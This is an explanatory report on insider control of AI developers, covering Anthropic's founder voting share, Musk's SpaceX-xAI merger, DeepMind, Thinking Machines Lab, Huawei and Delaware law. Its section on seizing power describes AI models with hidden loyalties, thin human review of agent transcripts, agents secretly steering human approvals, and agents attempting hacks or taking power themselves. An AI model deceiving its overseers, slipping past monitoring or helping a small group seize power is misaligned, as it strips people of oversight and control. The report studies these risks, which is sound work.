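Anthropic justifies the founders' majority by saying that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It warned investors that it might make decisions that conflict with their financial interests, and gave examples of its restraint. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model particularly powerful for cybersecurity, and chose not to develop image and video generators so that it could spend its computing power on research and safety.

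These examples reflect well on the founders but are weak evidence that they need a majority of the votes. Anthropic made these choices when the founders had no extra votes. Its private investors knew about the mission when they invested, and the founders might reasonably expect public shareholders to be less patient. Even so, impatient shareholders could not have taken over the board, because the Trust elects most of it.

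Anthropic also says that its structure makes an unwanted merger or takeover bid more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the danger. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum, but his price was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders. A hostile takeover of Anthropic would have been difficult even before the founder share existed, because directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse a bid, and most of Anthropic's directors answer to a Trust with no money at stake.

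The founders' voting majority matters more if they disagree with the Trust. Suppose the Trust's directors decided that Anthropic should merge with a more cautious rival. The founders could now block the merger, whereas previously the decision would have gone to all shareholders. Blocking it might protect the mission from a mistake by the trustees, or it might protect the founders' jobs. Anthropic acknowledged that the interests of the founders, the Trust and other shareholders might diverge.

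The founders' giving pledge is the best evidence that they did not seek control to enrich themselves. It covers about $111 billion of stock at the listing price. Each founder would still keep about $4 billion, and the causes they support would receive more if Anthropic's share price rose. So the pledge weakens the founders' personal motive to put profit first, but gives them no financial reason to slow down.

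Votes also don't protect a company from its competitors. thezvi reads the prospectus as a plan to build AI that improves AI because Anthropic would otherwise lose to its rivals, and he complains that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly, and wonders whether AI companies will keep their restrictions on dangerous answers as Chinese rivals offer models with fewer restrictions. With 61% of the votes, the founders can accept a loss of business that investors might otherwise have prevented, but they don't have to, and Anthropic has wide discretion over how to measure whether it is benefiting humanity.

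Investors in technology companies have increasingly accepted terms that favour founders. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years after listing, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control tends to look best in a period that includes those three years, and the higher returns may also reflect stronger companies' ability to insist on it. Few of the founders in Ritter's data had a trust that chose most of their companies' directors, and Anthropic told investors that its arrangement has no direct precedent among public companies.

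## How have insiders gained or sought control at other technology companies?

Anthropic's founders needed other shareholders' agreement to get a majority of the votes. Elon Musk already controlled both the rocket company SpaceX and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, when he merged them in February 2026. The founders of DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014, spent years asking for legal independence, which Google refused. Mira Murati, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, reportedly arranged to be able to outvote the rest of the board at her start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, has long said that its employees own it, but two scholars who studied its structure concluded that they do not.

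### Musk on both sides of a merger

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, it gave up that status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. After the change, xAI's directors no longer had to weigh a public benefit. TipRanks reports that xAI did not restore the status when it merged with the social network X in 2025, and it is now a limited liability company that SpaceX wholly owns.

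Musk had combined the finances of his companies before SpaceX bought xAI. xAI paid $33 billion in shares for X, which Musk also owned, and Tesla disclosed in January 2026 that it had invested $2 billion in xAI (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX agreed to buy xAI on 31 January and completed the purchase two days later. Philyaw and Curriden (2026) report in *Dallas Dealmaker Co-Leads Earth-Shattering $1.25T SpaceX Merger* that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion.

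SpaceX paid mainly in its own shares, so the ratio between the two values mattered more than either value alone. At those values, xAI's shareholders received a fifth of the combined company and SpaceX's kept the rest. If xAI was really worth only $150 billion, the combined company would be worth $1.15 trillion. SpaceX's shareholders would own $920 billion of that, having lost $80 billion to xAI's shareholders. The price would matter a great deal to someone who owned shares in only one of the companies, but not to someone who owned 40% of each, who would gain and lose the same $32 billion.

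Few people without ties to Musk had a say in that ratio. According to SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), xAI's "sole director" approved the merger. That director was almost certainly Musk, who sat on xAI's board and signed the agreement as xAI's president. SpaceX's directors approved the merger unanimously, and its chief financial officer, who works for Musk, signed for the company.

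The merger also needed a majority of the votes at each company and a majority of the votes of xAI's preferred stock. Outside investors in xAI could have blocked the merger in the preferred stock vote, unless Musk owned most of that stock himself. The agreement did not require approval by a majority of the shareholders other than Musk. Its list of approvals includes none from a committee of independent directors, although SpaceX could have used one without listing it.

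Some of SpaceX's directors might have resisted a bad deal. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, classed three of the directors serving at the time as independent: Donald Harrison of Google and the venture investors Steve Jurvetson and Luke Nosek. But the stock exchange's test of independence is mainly about a director's ties to the company, not to its controlling shareholder, Elon Musk. Jurvetson had spent 11 years on Tesla's board, and Nosek had co-founded PayPal with Musk.

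Another director, Antonio Gracias, runs Valor, an investment firm that leases computing equipment to xAI. The leases call for payments of about $20.2 billion over their terms, and xAI's subsidiaries had already paid Valor $885 million in 2025. Gracias therefore had a reason to want xAI to have a richer parent company.

xAI needed one. It had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). Musk defended the merger on the ground that AI will need data centres in space, because those on Earth cannot get enough energy without harming communities and the environment. He may be right, but that doesn't show that a fifth of the combined company was a fair price for xAI.

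The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' legal liability, argues that Musk benefited from merging the companies while both were private. A merger of listed companies would normally have involved independent committees, outside opinions on the price and public disclosure of the boards' deliberations, and would probably have led to a lawsuit. Instead, Musk could in effect set the companies' relative values and tell investors afterwards. The blog adds that the timing may only have postponed the scrutiny until SpaceX listed.

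Musk has proposed merging SpaceX and Tesla, which are both now listed. Each company has a special committee of directors and its own banks to negotiate the deal, according to Singh, in *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger*. Musk has withdrawn from the talks, though SpaceX says that any deal would need his approval. *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026) reports that the committees had not reached an agreement by 3 December 2026. Tesla's other shareholders could block the merger, because the holders of half of all Tesla shares must vote in favour and Musk owns less than a fifth.

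In 2016 Tesla bought SolarCity, a struggling solar company that Musk's cousins had founded. Musk owned about 22% of both companies and publicly supported the deal. Shareholders accused him of rescuing his own investment, and the litigation lasted years. Tesla's directors settled for $60 million, and the courts eventually upheld the purchase, according to The Korea Times' *Musk's public endorsement of SpaceX-Tesla deal may throw a wrench in talks* (2026). When Musk endorsed a merger between Tesla and SpaceX in October 2026, some people working on it feared a similar dispute.

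### SpaceX's ten-vote shares

SpaceX moved to Texas in 2024. Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, links the move to a Delaware ruling, later overturned, that struck down Musk's pay package at Tesla. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026 with two classes of voting stock. Class A shares, which the public could buy, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten.

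Before SpaceX's listing, Musk held 93.6% of its Class B stock and 85.1% of all votes. CalPERS, which manages pensions for California's public employees, and two New York officials had objected to the structure in a letter to the company. They put Musk's votes at 79% and his equity stake at 42%, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX's higher figure of 85.1% includes 1.3 billion shares that Musk can vote but has not yet earned, and options on another 350 million.

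Class B holders choose 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five on a board of eight. Only they can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive, so according to the letter, he cannot be removed unless he votes for it (Fortune).

This power hardly depends on how much of SpaceX Musk owns. In May 2026, other people held about 384 million Class B shares, which normally become Class A shares when sold. If Musk sold everything except slightly more than 384 million Class B shares, he would own about 3% of SpaceX and have about a fifth of the general votes. He would still choose five of the eight directors, and nobody else could dismiss him. At Anthropic, by contrast, a trust chooses most of the directors.

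Shareholders who object to a decision will find it hard to sue. SpaceX's rules, which rely on recent Texas law, set several conditions:

- A shareholder, or a group acting together, needs 3% of the stock to sue on the company's behalf, for example because it overpaid for something. At the merger valuation of $1.25 trillion, 3% is worth $37.5 billion.
- To hold a director or officer liable, they must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers.
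- Disputes go to a Texas business court or, if a court refuses to send them there, usually to private arbitration. Shareholders cannot sue as a class unless SpaceX agrees.

SpaceX warned that courts might refuse to enforce some of these rules. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* expect a challenge and think the ban on class actions could leave the company with an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

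Investors who disliked the terms could decline to buy, but funds that track an index have less choice. Whitehead notes that Nasdaq now lets a large new company join its main index after 15 trading days rather than three months, and funds that track it must then buy the shares. Whitehead still sees some logic in founder control, since most banks that failed in the global financial crisis had met the usual standards of good governance on paper.

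A controlling founder still depends on managers to carry out his decisions. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that co-founder Jimmy Ba ignored Musk's directives and fired Kim for raising concerns. CNA's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports that neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately responded. If Kim is right, Musk's votes did not ensure that xAI followed the safety policy he wanted.

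### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders sought protection before they sold the company to Google. According to 9to5Google, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. The agreement gave an Ethics Board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built. The board's membership was secret, but all three founders were rumoured to be on it.

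This was an unusual concession for a buyer. But a right to control AGI has little effect until AGI exists, and in the meantime Google owned the company and paid for its computing power.

DeepMind's founders later negotiated with Google for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, describes proposals that included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. The Verge Today reports that the founders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Google ended the talks in April 2021.

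Google's most likely reason was financial, since it was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted to earn something from the research. Nonprofits generally have no shareholders, so Google might have had to keep paying for work it no longer owned. A partial spin-out would have left Google with a stake but less say over how DeepMind used its technology.

Google owned DeepMind, so it could refuse without holding a vote or paying anyone. DeepMind's researchers could have threatened to resign together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but few companies other than Google could have offered to hire them all, as Microsoft offered to do for OpenAI's staff.

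Google gave DeepMind an ethics board instead of independence. The board, made up mostly of Google executives, would review DeepMind's work. The original agreement would have taken control of AGI away from Google, but under the new arrangement, Google managers would judge whether a Google project was ethical. It is unclear whether the original agreement is still in force.

### Thinking Machines Lab

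Murati had seen OpenAI's board dismiss Sam Altman, partly on evidence she had supplied. At her own company, she reportedly negotiated terms that would prevent a board from dismissing her. Fortune (2025), citing The Information, described a planned $2 billion investment at a $10 billion valuation, led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Murati's vote on the board would count for one more than all the other directors' votes combined.

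Murati would have one more vote than the other directors combined. On a board of five, she would have five votes and the others would have four. Adding directors would not help her opponents, because her votes would increase too. If the investors appointed eight directors, she would have nine votes. The other directors could advise and question her, but they could not dismiss her or stop a decision.

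Musk's control of SpaceX depends on his shares, which he could sell. A weighted board vote need not depend on shares, so Murati might keep control even if later investors reduced her stake to very little. Her company was only seven months old, and investors who disliked the terms could put their money elsewhere. But Fortune described a deal that had not yet closed, so the final terms may have differed.

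In January 2026 Murati announced at a staff meeting that she had fired Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, for poor performance and for talking to competitors. Two other researchers, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, resigned by Slack message before the meeting ended, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that several important employees went back to OpenAI.

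The departures cast doubt on a planned investment at a $50 billion valuation. Murati's vote could protect her from her directors, but it could not stop researchers from leaving or make investors commit money. It is unclear whether she still has that vote.

### Who controls Huawei?

Huawei describes itself as employee-owned. A holding company owns the business, and a "trade union committee" owns about 99% of the holding company. The founder, Ren Zhengfei, owns the rest.

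Balding and Clarke (2019), in *Who Owns Huawei?*, concluded that Huawei's employees neither own nor control the company. According to The China Project's *Who owns Huawei?*, they drew on company records, Chinese press reports and lawsuits involving Huawei's employees. Employees have no real shares in Huawei or its holding company, only contracts for "virtual stock" that entitle them to part of the profits. NCEO's *Is Huawei Really Employee Owned?* (2019) summarizes the paper as finding that employees hold 99% of the economic value but no control rights.

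Balding and Clarke also argued that the state may effectively own Huawei if the committee really owns its stake and works as Chinese trade unions generally do, since trade unions in China are public bodies. Both conditions are open to dispute, and Clarke later acknowledged that the argument was hypothetical. The China Project calls this part of the paper speculative, but does not say the same of the findings about virtual stock.

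Huawei defended its independence and held a press conference to rebut the paper, Li reported in the South China Morning Post. The company says the union plays no part in running the business. Employees who hold the virtual stock elect a Representatives' Commission, with one vote per share, and the commission elects the board. In 2019 the commission had 115 members and the board had 17.

Pekingnology's *Who Really Owns Huawei?* presents a reply to Balding and Clarke. The reply argues that the union holds the shares on the employees' behalf, and cites an opinion of China's highest court that the registered holder of a share is not always its real owner. Pekingnology's *Prof. Balding has (apparently) responded to this newsletter on Huawei* contains a rejoinder, apparently by Balding, which objects that Huawei has itself argued against employees who claimed to own real shares, and that Chinese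 courts have regularly ruled against such employees.

If that account of the court cases is right, Huawei argued in court against its own public description of its ownership, which is strong evidence about who legally owns the company. It is weaker evidence about control, because employees could still choose the board through the commission without owning real shares, provided the elections are genuine. Even then, votes are weighted by shareholding, so senior managers with large holdings probably have much more say than junior engineers. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the commission could remove Huawei's leaders or only confirms them.

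### How the four cases compare

| | Who held power before | Who could refuse | What the insiders gave in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX and xAI | Musk, at both companies | SpaceX's directors, and perhaps xAI's preferred shareholders | A fifth of the combined company, to xAI's shareholders, including Musk |
| DeepMind | Google | Google | Nothing that persuaded Google |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Murati, as founder | The first large investors | Shares in the company, for a reported $2 billion |
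| Huawei | Disputed | Unclear | Most of the profits, to staff, if managers hold the real control |

Only DeepMind's founders had to win control back from an owner, and they failed. Murati negotiated her control while investors were still competing to fund her company. Musk already had voting control, so other shareholders' main protection was the judgement of directors he could replace.

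## What could go wrong when insiders control a developer of powerful AI?

Insiders who control an AI company can keep a failing leader in office, make deals that favour themselves and pick successors without outside approval. A few of them might even use the company's AI to gain power far beyond it. A chapter in the Harvard Law Review argues nearly the opposite, that purpose-led AI companies go wrong because the people guarding the purpose are too weak to resist staff and investors who want profit. Both dangers can be real, and both depend on how much a company still needs its people.

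### Leaders whom nobody can remove

At an ordinary listed company, a chief executive who performs badly eventually loses the support of the board or of the shareholders who elect it. A founder with most of the votes faces much less risk of this. This matters more at an AI company, because a bad safety decision may not reduce profits until the decision can no longer be undone.

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of pushing back against shareholder activists who had raised the subject at annual meetings. The activists could not have won a vote against Zuckerberg. But if ordinary shareholders had held control, they might not have acted sooner, because Meta was very profitable for most of that time and many investors might have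 sided with its managers anyway.

Anthropic's founders hold their majority jointly, so in principle four of them could outvote a failing colleague. NDTV's opinion column *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* predicts groupthink instead. Former employees told the columnist that it was hard to contradict the company's prevailing view of existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity. This testimony is anonymous and concerns conversations among staff, so it shows little about how the founders would treat one another in a crisis.

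The stronger protection at Anthropic is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose four directors can dismiss the chief executive without the founders' consent. But the trustees might be lax, and it is unclear who would correct them. According to the Harvard chapter, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Anthropic's legal advisers have written that the company and large, long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees. Shareholders might well sue trustees who cost them money, but they would have little reason to sue over a dangerous plan that was profitable.

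Secure control also protects careful leaders, whom investors might otherwise dismiss for giving up revenue. Outsiders have to judge a leader before that control is secure, because they may be unable to remove the leader afterward.

### Deals that favour the insiders

Insiders who help set the terms on which a former owner gives up its stake can enrich themselves. The owner of an AI company is in a particularly weak position, because people outside the company may not have seen its most valuable product. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and think they may increasingly hold back public releases to stay ahead of competitors.

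Suppose a charity owns a tenth of an AI company that outsiders value at $200 billion and sells its stake to the managers for $20 billion. The managers know that an unreleased model will raise the company's value to $300 billion. The charity has lost $10 billion, even though an adviser who looked only at the accounts would have called the price fair.

OpenAI's restructuring is the closest real case, since the nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the caps on terms that outsiders cannot fully check. But two attorneys general examined the exchange, and no court has found that the nonprofit received too little. Anthropic's founders took voting power without taking a larger share of the profits, so any loss to other shareholders came through a lower price for their stock.

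Self-dealing mostly moves money from one set of owners to another. It matters to the public when the owner losing money is a charity, which would have spent it on the public, or when a side deal affects someone's judgement about safety. For example, a director whose firm leases computers to the company, as one SpaceX director's firm does, has a reason to want the company to keep expanding.

### Amoral drift

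The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to drop their social commitments over time. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 each while it limits its pollution and would be worth $130 if it stopped. A bidder who plans to pollute offers $115 a share. A small shareholder may hate pollution, but their decision almost certainly won't change the outcome, so they may as well take the extra $15 a share. If most shareholders reason this way, the bidder wins. Directors who foresee this may abandon the pollution limits first, to raise the share price and deter bidders.

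Hart and Zingales suggest that a founder could prevent drift by taking power away from shareholders, for example through unequal voting rights or a board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI and Anthropic both took similar steps. The Harvard chapter argues that the two companies guarded against the wrong people, because they gave large financial stakes to staff and suppliers, whom it calls "superstakeholders". An unhappy shareholder in a start-up can do little harm, but researchers can leave and a cloud provider can cut off access to its computers. Altman told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

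Shares also change how employees feel about risk. Someone who earns only a salary gains little if the company's gamble succeeds and may lose a job if it fails. But if a researcher has $5 million in shares, and a gamble is equally likely to triple the company's value or wipe it out, the shares would be worth $7.5 million on average afterwards. A skilled AI researcher can also soon find another job if the company collapses. The researcher may therefore want the company to take the gamble, without considering any harm to the public.

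The amounts at stake are often larger than that. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of current and former employees with at least two years' service, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Anyone who sold the full $2 million still had at least $8 million in shares at the offer price, which valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. The company listed the next year at roughly $1.5 trillion. Even at the 2025 price, a safety delay that lowered the share price by 5% would have cost such a person at least $400,000, which could be reason enough to keep quiet about a safety concern without being ordered to.

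The chapter's main evidence is the OpenAI staff revolt of 2023, though it says it can only speculate about what happened. Some employees have acted against their financial interests. Former OpenAI staff joined the campaign against the company's restructuring, and many Anthropic employees have pledged shares to charity. Tying pay to safety results might help, but performance-based share awards usually pay out after three years, and some harms could take longer to appear.

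Guardians of a company's mission can also do too much, according to a paper summarised in EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors who chose their own successors could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 these directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence. Several American states sold their Unilever investments, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee what it needed to permanently sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had wanted to stop.

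The paper counts OpenAI's board in 2023 as a second failure of this kind. It argues that guardians who have no financial stake and answer to nobody may hurt both investors and their own cause. This is an argument for leaving power with people who know the business, but the paper identifies only three companies with such guardians, and the third, Anthropic, has had its arrangement for only a few years.

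### Successors whom nobody outside chose

People may trust a company's founders personally, but control can pass to someone else. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that OpenAI's current directors were "probably not going to do anything crazy" in the near term. He wants people to judge the structure over decades and to imagine successors "who are not as congenial".

The Anthropic founders' confidential list of successors might include such people. The company has also planned for someone with no commitment to its mission getting hold of the Trust's special share. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions in that case, according to a Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard. That would be a weak restraint, because directors may weigh the public benefit against profit.

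Succession is a problem for outside guardians too. At Ben & Jerry's, the independent directors and Unilever settled their conflicts in private for about two decades before they fell out publicly. Anthropic's trustees also elect their own replacements. But a founder's successor might inherit a top executive job along with the votes, whereas a new trustee gets neither a job at the company nor a share of its profits.

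How much this matters depends on how fast AI develops. The blogger thezvi expects the founder share to last well past the date when Anthropic anticipates the "singularity", the point when AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow. If Anthropic is right about that date, the present founders will make the most important decisions. If AI develops more slowly, their successors will make more of those decisions.

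### What outsiders cannot see

Trustees, shareholders and officials can act only on what they know about an AI company, and most of that comes from insiders. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies are passing their research to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The companies report on this voluntarily and irregularly, and each uses its own measures.

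Independent checks have had limits as well. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent part of autumn 2026 inside Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Pistillo and colleagues call this the most extensive independent assessment so far, but most of its decisive evidence was redacted. A planned check on how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through the study.

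The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They would need managers or technical staff to tell them what an internal model can do. Stock market rules offer limited help, because a prospectus is mainly about money. thezvi found that Anthropic's prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly.

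Other owners would keep secrets too. Investors don't want rivals to copy a company's methods, a government would probably classify much of the work, and some secrecy keeps dangerous models from being stolen. Insiders may also choose to be open. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes previously unreported internal data, and the company gave METR access. Insider control matters if insiders later choose secrecy, because no outside shareholder has enough votes to insist on openness.

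### Could a few leaders use AI to seize power?

An AI company's leaders can gain influence without breaking any law. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that companies select leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI, and that these leaders expect enormous personal rewards from it. It predicts that they will lobby against restraint and may use their own AI to win over the public. One AI company has apparently already funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. However, investor-owned companies also lobby, and most large industries do so without threatening democracy.

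*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes a graver danger. Its argument, in outline, is as follows.

1. People who seize power illegally have always needed many others to help them, including soldiers and officials. If enough of those people refuse, the attempt fails.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do much of their work, so a leader would need far fewer willing people.
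3. The people who build an AI system can influence whom it obeys. They could make it openly loyal to one leader, or hide that loyalty so that colleagues and customers do not notice it.
4. A handful of people may be the only ones with access to the most capable systems. This becomes more likely if AI speeds up AI research and one company pulls far ahead.
5. A small group could therefore take power, and might be hard to dislodge because it would no longer depend on other people's cooperation.

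Leaders of AI companies currently need researchers and engineers, who can refuse to build something or tell the public about it.

AI has taken over a good deal of the work of AI companies' employees. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that AI "leads" 26% of its research and development, up from less than 1% six months earlier. This means that AI does most of a task from a general request, while people supervise and approve the result. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time, nearly six for each of its roughly 5,300 employees. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 days of agents' work for every day of human work.

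Even so, Anthropic still needed its researchers. According to Globaia, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup. That AI contribution came mainly from helping people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions of its own to the most important parts of training, so a leader whose researchers walked out today would struggle to build the next model. People also still make the decisions that are hardest to reverse, such as whether to release a model.

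Staff also restrain leaders by noticing what is going on, and this check could weaken long before AI can replace them. Each week Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of what agents did), and people read about 50 of those, or roughly one in every one to two million of all transcripts. If a leader told agents to do something improper, very few colleagues would be likely to come across it. Requiring people to approve important decisions might not help much either. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues describe, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting 86% of the time.

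They report that the leading companies expect AI to run the whole research process, including the decisions, by 2027 or 2028. If that happens, the second step will look much stronger within a company. But the agents may not obey. No company can yet guarantee that its agents share its goals, and some agents have already tried to hack government websites and other companies. A leader who relied on such agents to seize power would give them the means to take it themselves, with few people left to stop them. This risk should deter a cautious leader, but a reckless one would make both dangers worse.

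Replacing researchers is also not the same as replacing an army or a court. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power alone does not establish that people will lose control permanently. Anyone who predicts this has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Anthropic, for example, rents much of its computing power from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which could cut it off. A company that owned all its data centres would be harder to stop.

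A leader would not need to own shares to attempt any of this, because the attempt would depend on access to the systems. Votes matter once somebody becomes suspicious, because they determine who can remove the leader. Anthropic's board could dismiss its chief executive, whereas nobody at SpaceX can dismiss Musk without his consent.

The Harvard chapter and *AI-Enabled Coups* may describe different stages of the same company. While a company depends on its staff, they can push it toward profit and can also refuse a leader's orders. As AI takes over their work, they lose both powers, and threatening to resign no longer gives them leverage. Founders would still have influence through their votes, and suppliers through the computers they provide.

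### The case for insider control

Founders who built the technology are better placed than most trustees or shareholders to tell whether a safety test is any good. They can also give up revenue without worrying that investors will replace them.

Anthropic accepted this kind of loss in its dispute with the US government. In 2026 the Trump administration wanted the company to remove guardrails, which limit what its AI will do. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*). President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in March government lawyers argued in court that the company was an "unacceptable risk to national security" (Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*).

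This is good evidence that insiders will sometimes defend a principle even when they stand to lose a lot. It doesn't show that they need a majority of the votes to do so, because the dispute came before the founder share existed. Resisting a government is also not always desirable, because founders who can refuse an abusive order can also refuse a lawful one. An elected government has a better claim than seven founders to decide how a country defends itself.

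There are also limits to the losses founders can accept. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, or $45 billion to $64 billion a year. It owes $252 billion of this to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the computers. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026 and raised roughly $107 billion more around its listing. With no revenue, this money would cover four or five years of the cloud payments if Anthropic spent nothing on salaries or anything else. thezvi puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. If all of that fell due over the same period, the money would last two or three years.

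The founders could therefore afford to hold back a dangerous model for some time, but they might not choose to. They believe that Anthropic has to stay at the front of the field to make AI safer, and each of them held stock worth about $20 billion at the listing price. The NDTV column compares this belief to Facebook's mission of "connecting people", which the company invoked while it changed its newsfeed in ways that spread divisive posts. A sense of mission can lead insiders to accept losses, but it can also persuade them that whatever helps the company grow is good for the world.

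### Would another owner be safer?

Insiders who control a company are harder to remove than managers who answer to scattered shareholders, and they are freer to choose their own successors. But their control also makes the company safer from hostile bidders and impatient funds. Staff with valuable shares have the same incentives under either arrangement. Government ownership would remove most of the financial incentives, but it would put the most capable AI under the same authority as the army and the police.

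| Risk | Insiders in control | Scattered shareholders | A government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | High, unless an outside body can dismiss the leaders | Lower, but investors may dismiss a leader for being careful | Depends on elections and courts |
| Self-dealing | High where insiders approve their own deals | Lower, though managers still know more than owners | Political favours instead of profits |
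| Staff wealth | Present wherever staff hold shares | The same | Small, if staff earn only salaries |
| Succession | Insiders choose | Directors whom shareholders elect choose | Voters or officials choose |
| Secrecy | High | High | Probably higher |
| Seizure of power | Leaders have access to the AI and are hard to dismiss | Leaders have the same access but are easier to dismiss | Leaders have access to the AI and command of the armed forces |

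Spreading powerful AI among many owners would make it harder for any one of them to dominate the rest. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that this would also make it less clear whether anyone could monitor how all of them used the AI.

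## What does the law require when insiders take control?

American company law lets insiders take control as long as they deal fairly with the other owners. The strictest rules apply when insiders stand on both sides of a deal, for example when a chief executive buys the company. Most of these rules come from Delaware, which relaxed them in 2025. Federal rules cover buy-outs of listed companies and purchases by employee stock ownership plans, and charity law covers nonprofits. All these rules mainly concern price, process and disclosure, and none requires a check on whether the new controllers are fit to run a company that builds dangerous technology.

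### The entire fairness test

Delaware judges normally leave business decisions to directors who are informed, act in good faith and have no stake in the outcome. When the person who controls a company is also doing a deal with it, judges by default apply a much stricter test called entire fairness, under which the insiders must prove that both the process and the price were fair. The process includes who proposed the deal, who negotiated it, and what the insiders told everyone else.

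Insiders can avoid this test by giving the power to refuse the deal to a committee of directors who have no stake in it, or to the other shareholders through a vote. In a case about Match Group, which owns dating apps, the Delaware Supreme Court (2024) held that a controlling shareholder needed both protections to get the lighter review. Using only one shifted the burden of proof to the shareholders who sued, who then had to show that the deal was unfair.

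Senate Bill 21, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), changed this in March 2025. One protection is now enough for most deals with a controlling shareholder. If the insiders use it properly, a court cannot block the deal or award damages for a breach of duty. A deal that takes the company private still needs both. The committee must have at least two disinterested directors and the power to say no, and it must act "in good faith and without gross negligence". Insiders who skip these protections can still defend a deal by proving it was fair.

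The law also made directors' independence harder to challenge. If a listed company's board decides that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, judges presume that the director is disinterested. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Lessons On Director Independence From In Re Cloudflare* (2026) explains that only substantial and specific facts can overcome this presumption.

A Clearway Energy shareholder challenged the law after accusing the company of overpaying its majority owner for an asset related to an Idaho wind project. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 27 February 2026. It reasoned that the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, could still hear such claims, and that the legislature had only changed how that court reviews them and what it can order (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21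 Provisions*, 2026). The law also covers older deals, except where a lawsuit was already pending on 17 February 2025 (Cooley, *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments*, 2026).

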